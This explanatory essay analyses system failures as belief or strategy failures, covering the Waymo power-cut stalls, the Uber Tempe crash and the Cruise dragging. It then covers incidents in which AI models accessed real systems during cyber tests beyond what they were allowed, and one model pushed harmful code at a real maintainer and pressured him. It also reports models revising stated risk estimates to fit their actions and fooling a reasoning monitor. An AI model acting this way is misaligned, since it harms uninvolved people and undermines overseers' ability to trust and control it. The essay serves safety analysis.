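The cars' design covered dark traffic lights, as the 7,000 crossings show, but the fallback failed. Asking for confirmation works if requests are rare and come from different cars at different times, and the power cut gave hundreds of cars the same reason to ask at once. As Philip Koopman, who researches automated vehicle safety, said in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, "If you have thousands of robotaxis that stop, you have a problem." Suppose that 20 remote workers can together answer 2,400 requests an hour, or 120 each. At 2,000 requests an hour, almost no car waits long. At 3,000, the backlog grows by 600 an hour, and after one hour a new request takes 15 minutes to reach a worker. A fallback therefore has its own design domain, and one of its limits is the number of systems that use it at the same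 time.

The next backup, Waymo's hotline for emergency services, failed for a related reason. City dispatchers called it 31 times and spent most of two hours and 36 minutes on hold. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo blamed the surge in requests for both the slow answers on the hotline and the waiting cars. Backups that can fail from the same cause offer much less protection than backups that fail independently.

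The figures do not measure how much harm the backlog did. Waymo points out that its 1,593 stops include cars held up by ordinary congestion, and the city admits that it can't easily separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. The car at the substation was in the way well before the surge in requests, so the backlog may have played no part in that case. But city staff were too busy to record every incident, and at the hearing Waymo declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many remote workers it had per car.

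The power cut also changes the loss calculation. If a stopped car adds to a jam and help is slow, the fallback might carry a loss of 20 inside the domain and 60 outside, instead of 2 and 10. The probability of being inside the domain that justifies continuing then falls from 97.8% to about 67%. A car that puts this probability at 90% should stop and request help on an ordinary day but cross carefully during the power cut. Applying this rule requires data on how long help is taking, so engineers need to monitor the fallback as well as the domain.

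Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as having a power cut, so its cars can expect dark signals there and send fewer requests. This corrects the cars' beliefs about power cuts, but another event that affects many cars at once could still overload the fallback. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported that heavy traffic after a fireworks display on 4 July 2026 stranded dozens of Waymo cars, and that some ran out of power and needed towing.

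San Francisco wants the state to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet, and joint exercises to test them. The rules for expanding an ODD do not yet require this. When Waymo applied to carry passengers in a larger area, San Diego's transit agency objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trams, and cited the power cut. CPUC staff asked Waymo for its procedures during major disruptions, but ruled the objection outside the scope of their review because road safety is the DMV's responsibility. They approved the expansion in August 2026.

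## Failures in deployment and what gave way

In the San Francisco power cut, the cars could handle dark traffic lights, but their fallback failed. Other failures start with a false belief or a bad choice. The earlier definitions suggest a way to tell these two apart. If the system would have met its requirement with a correct belief and the same strategy, it was a belief failure. After a crash, investigators have to work this out by calculation or simulation. A language model is easier to examine because researchers can restart it from a recorded point, change the information it is given and see what it does.

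### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's automated test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data. The car had reported no sensor or system failure.

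The software predicted where an object would go from its class and its previously tracked positions. It typically expected a vehicle or bicycle in a lane to follow that lane. If it could not identify an object, it labelled it "other" and treated it as standing still. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using the positions it had recorded before the change. The design also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The software might still have predicted such a crossing if it had continuously classified the woman as a pedestrian, but it never did.

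| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between the next lane and standing still |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | standing still, partly in the car's lane |
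| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The software's wrong labels for the woman probably mattered less than its loss of her earlier positions. A program that kept those positions could have detected that she was moving sideways, however it labeled her. That might not have been enough, though, because the software also assumed that vehicles and bicycles follow their lanes.

The car could have stopped in time if the software had predicted her path correctly 2.5 seconds before impact, when it instead predicted that she would move along the next lane. Up to that point, the failure was therefore one of belief. The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, and could increase its braking by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. Within these limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop, and the recorded speeds put it at that distance about 2.2 seconds before impact.

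The software correctly predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph, but its strategy then failed. When avoiding a collision required more braking than the limits allowed, the software suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this pause because it feared the car would react violently to false alarms. It relied on the operator to take over during the pause, but the software did not alert her when the pause began. If the collision was still unavoidable afterwards, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gently. It was not designed to brake hard just to soften the impact.

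Removing the pause alone would have helped little, because with the same braking limits the car would still have hit the woman at roughly 30 to 35 mph. Volvo had built its own emergency braking system into the car, but it was inactive whenever Uber's software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that system started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. It avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. A different strategy could therefore have prevented the death, or at least made it much less likely, even if the system's belief had still become correct very late.

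The fallback also failed. The operator looked down for about five of the last six seconds, and the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. The NTSB gives her distraction as the probable cause and lists Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. This is consistent with a diagnosis of belief failure, since an attentive operator could have made up for the false belief.

A check of the operational design domain would have found nothing wrong. The road was dry, the speed was within the limit Uber had set, and Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. Computing the tolerated set of the belief formation would have exposed the problem if someone had included a pedestrian away from a crossing among the deviations. During the drive, a stability monitor could have reacted to the label changing more than five times in 4.4 seconds, even without access to the correct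 label. But braking after every few changes could bring back the false alarms that Uber had tried to avoid.

After the crash, Uber addressed all three failures. The software now kept an object's history when reclassifying it, braked as hard as its limits allowed even when it could not avoid a collision, and left Volvo's emergency braking available.

### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which also hit her. Fortune (2024) reports that the taxi stopped, then began to pull over with the woman pinned underneath and dragged her 20 feet.

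According to the recall filing published by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, one component of the taxi detected collisions and selected the fallback response. In many cases the taxi would pull out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was, depending on factors such as whether the impact was frontal or from the side. The design assumed that the taxi could tell one kind of impact from another. This case departed from the design conditions because another car had thrown a person under the taxi. Carrier Management (2024) reports that only her legs remained in view of the lidar. The taxi registered a side impact and pulled over.

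By the test, this is a belief failure, because the same rule should have kept the taxi in place if it had identified the kind of impact correctly. Testing how well the taxi recognised objects would not have revealed the error, which concerned what had just happened to the woman. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Exponent, an engineering firm, found that the taxi had correctly detected, classified and tracked both her and the other car.

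The taxi had a second false belief. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the taxi failed to identify that it was already in the lane next to the kerb. If it had identified this, it might have had no reason to move, however it classified the impact. Correcting either belief could therefore have prevented the dragging, so calling only one of them the cause would be arbitrary.

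The strategy was also partly at fault. The car had tracked a person up to the collision and then could not locate her, so a more cautious belief would have included both a side impact and a frontal one. The car would then have been undecided under Rakow's definition. Staying put after a side impact blocks a lane, but moving after a frontal impact can drag a person along, so Rakow's algorithm would favour staying put if the engineers ranked avoiding injury above clearing the road.

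Beliefs should therefore be judged by their adequacy, taking into account the direction of the error. Engineers could have asked which misjudged impacts lead the car to move when it should stay, and excluded those from the errors they tolerated. An instruction to start the fallback when in doubt would not have been enough, because the fallback itself depended on a belief about the collision.

### Real systems taken for simulated ones

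Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. Each model had to find a secret piece of data on a fictional target. The tests were designed to run without internet access, and the instructions told the models they had none, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The instructions also did not specify which systems the models were allowed to approach.

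The false statement about the internet resembled one of Rakow's hard beliefs, except that evidence could overturn it, and the models found plenty of such evidence. The researchers reran parts of three incidents with altered information to see what difference the evidence made. The table lists what each model stated, because researchers cannot read out a language model's belief as a set of worlds.

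| Model | What it stated about its target | Added information | Effect on conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | real, but part of the exercise | the company has existed for years | acted against it in 67% of reruns, compared with 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | real, but part of the exercise | a notice that access is not permitted | acted against it in 23%, mostly just reading |
| internal research model | part of a replica of the internet | a sentence in its own reasoning that the target is real | stopped in 100%, compared with 14% for a neutral sentence |
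| Mythos 5 | simulated | stronger signs that the internet is real | no significant change, at about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | simulated | an explicit notice that the system is on the public internet | dropped its original plan in 100%, but looked for a simulated alternative in 22% |

Opus 4.7's attacks mostly stopped when the notice contradicted its belief that it had permission. If the researchers had only added evidence that the company was real, they might have wrongly concluded that the model's beliefs had no influence on its conduct. This was largely a belief failure, but the model had hardly ever checked whether it had permission, which Anthropic calls reckless.

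The internal research model is also a case of belief failure. It ran tests to find out whether the internet was real, but it weighed the evidence badly. In its written reasoning, it treated 31% of the evidence from this period as a sign of a real system. A separate copy of the model, given the same items one at a time, treated 66% of them that way.

Mythos 5 is harder to classify. At one point in its run, it wrote that the target might be real in about 11% of reruns. The stronger signs raised that share to 88%, yet it went ahead as often as before. One reading is that it stopped only when it was certain of doing harm. With the illustrative values from the previous section, a system should start its fallback once the chance of being outside its domain exceeds about 2.2%. In one exchange, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When the researchers asked why it was continuing,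 it lowered its estimate to between 1% and 2%, or less.

The estimate thus changed to fit the action, and other results support this. Separate copies of Mythos 5 took 79% of the material from the incident as signs of a real system, but the original model's reasoning during the run did so for only about 1% of its actions. When researchers questioned the model shortly after it had settled on its plan, it acknowledged possible real effects in about 88% of its answers. By the time it carried out the plan, it did so in almost none.

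This is a problem for the test as well as for the model, because if the plan influences the belief, nobody can correct one and be sure of leaving the other unchanged. Counting the model's own earlier text as part of what it observes would preserve Rakow's definition of belief formation, but the false belief would then be partly a product of the strategy. A reminder of which systems were in scope had a similar weakness. It stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when three more of the model's own turns came in between.

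In the fourth incident, the system mainly lacked a fallback. An early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the task, but the command did not work. It tried to give up seven more times during the run, and also broke into someone else's system. The internal research model had also lost its target. When the researchers gave it a way to end the task without penalty, it ended the task in every rerun within four turns of losing the target.

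A monitor for the assumption "no internet access" would have flagged all four incidents early, because any connection to a public address contradicts that assumption, whatever the model concludes. Monitoring the model's reasoning is less reliable. Anthropic found that its newer monitors of this kind would have caught the other incidents it tested but missed the one with Mythos 5, because the model's arguments also led the monitor to conclude, wrongly, that the environment was simulated.

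### Corrected statements and unchanged conduct

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had a similar incident in July 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately given the models internet access. Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs. In the most serious run, it tried to get harmful code into a real software project and pressured the maintainer. The model described the maintainer, a real person with no connection to the test, as simulated. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the model's actions in that run caused no real-world harm. The test's design relied on the model keeping to its assigned target even though it could reach others.

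In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident with simulated tools. They took the model's summary of its work from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person and that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

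With about four additions of information about who would suffer, the model's output described the attack as harmful and out of scope more often than not. With all 16 additions, the model still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

By the test, this is a strategy failure, since correcting the belief did not fix the conduct. But this assumes that the language model's answers reveal the belief it acts on. In Rakow's model, a system has one belief at a time, whereas a language model may treat a direct question and a long task differently. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its alignment training may carry over less well to long tasks. If so, the additions corrected its answers but did not change the belief behind its actions.

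The fault may also lie in how the goals are ranked. Rakow's model takes this ranking from the engineers. If training has in effect ranked finishing the task above sparing outsiders, a system can have true beliefs, plan well and still attack them. Better evidence and planning would not prevent this. The researchers suspect that training favoured task completion, but they call their evidence for this relatively indirect.

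The result seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one explicit notice made Mythos 5 drop its plan. But the two experiments concerned different incidents, and Anthropic's notice was in the latest output the model had received, while the 16 additions were part of a long summary. A reminder lost much of its effect after three turns, so where the information appeared may explain part of the difference.

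To measure how common such conduct is, the researchers ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 attempted to deliver an attack on an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and the other six in 8% or less. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 never did. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles as its reason for holding back, while Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5 may therefore not tolerate a deviation that removes some of those obstacles, so two systems with the same test record can have different tolerated sets.

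Rakow's definition of an autonomous decision suggests a check that would have flagged Mythos 5 before the incident. Engineers can compare a model's statements about an action with whether it takes that action, without knowing whether the stated belief is true. The check would have to include situations in which the model's statements acknowledge the harm. In the original run, Mythos 5 described the maintainer as simulated, so its statements and actions appeared to agree.

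### What investigators can recover afterwards

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, July 2026) treated the incidents as closer to operational failures caused by a mistaken belief, in which the models attacked real systems because they thought the systems were simulated. In September, Anthropic withdrew this diagnosis and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. Both accounts describe the same actions by the models, but before the second, researchers had rerun the incidents and looked for signs of doubt inside the models, although they consider the internal evidence weak.

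Uber's software recorded each classification and predicted path, so the NTSB could read the system's beliefs directly from the data. The agency still needed Volvo's simulation to estimate what a different strategy would have achieved, and that simulation assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at constant speed.

Much of the public account of the Cruise case comes from firms that Cruise hired. Smith (2024) points out that the law firm that wrote the main report also had Cruise and its owner, General Motors, as clients, and that the report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions. Early on, Cruise told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman, according to documents described by Fortune. Anyone who had only that account would not have known to ask why the car moved again.

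Reruns start from a record that already contains misconduct, which may make further misconduct more likely. The models may also detect that the replay is simulated. Newer Claude models attacked less in the institute's 100 scenarios, but they also more often identified the scenarios as alignment tests. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot say how much of the improvement would carry over to situations that don't look like a test.

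A single transcript can also wrongly suggest that a true belief was enough to end an attack. The internal research model eventually recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped attacking it. When the researchers restarted the model at that moment, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns.
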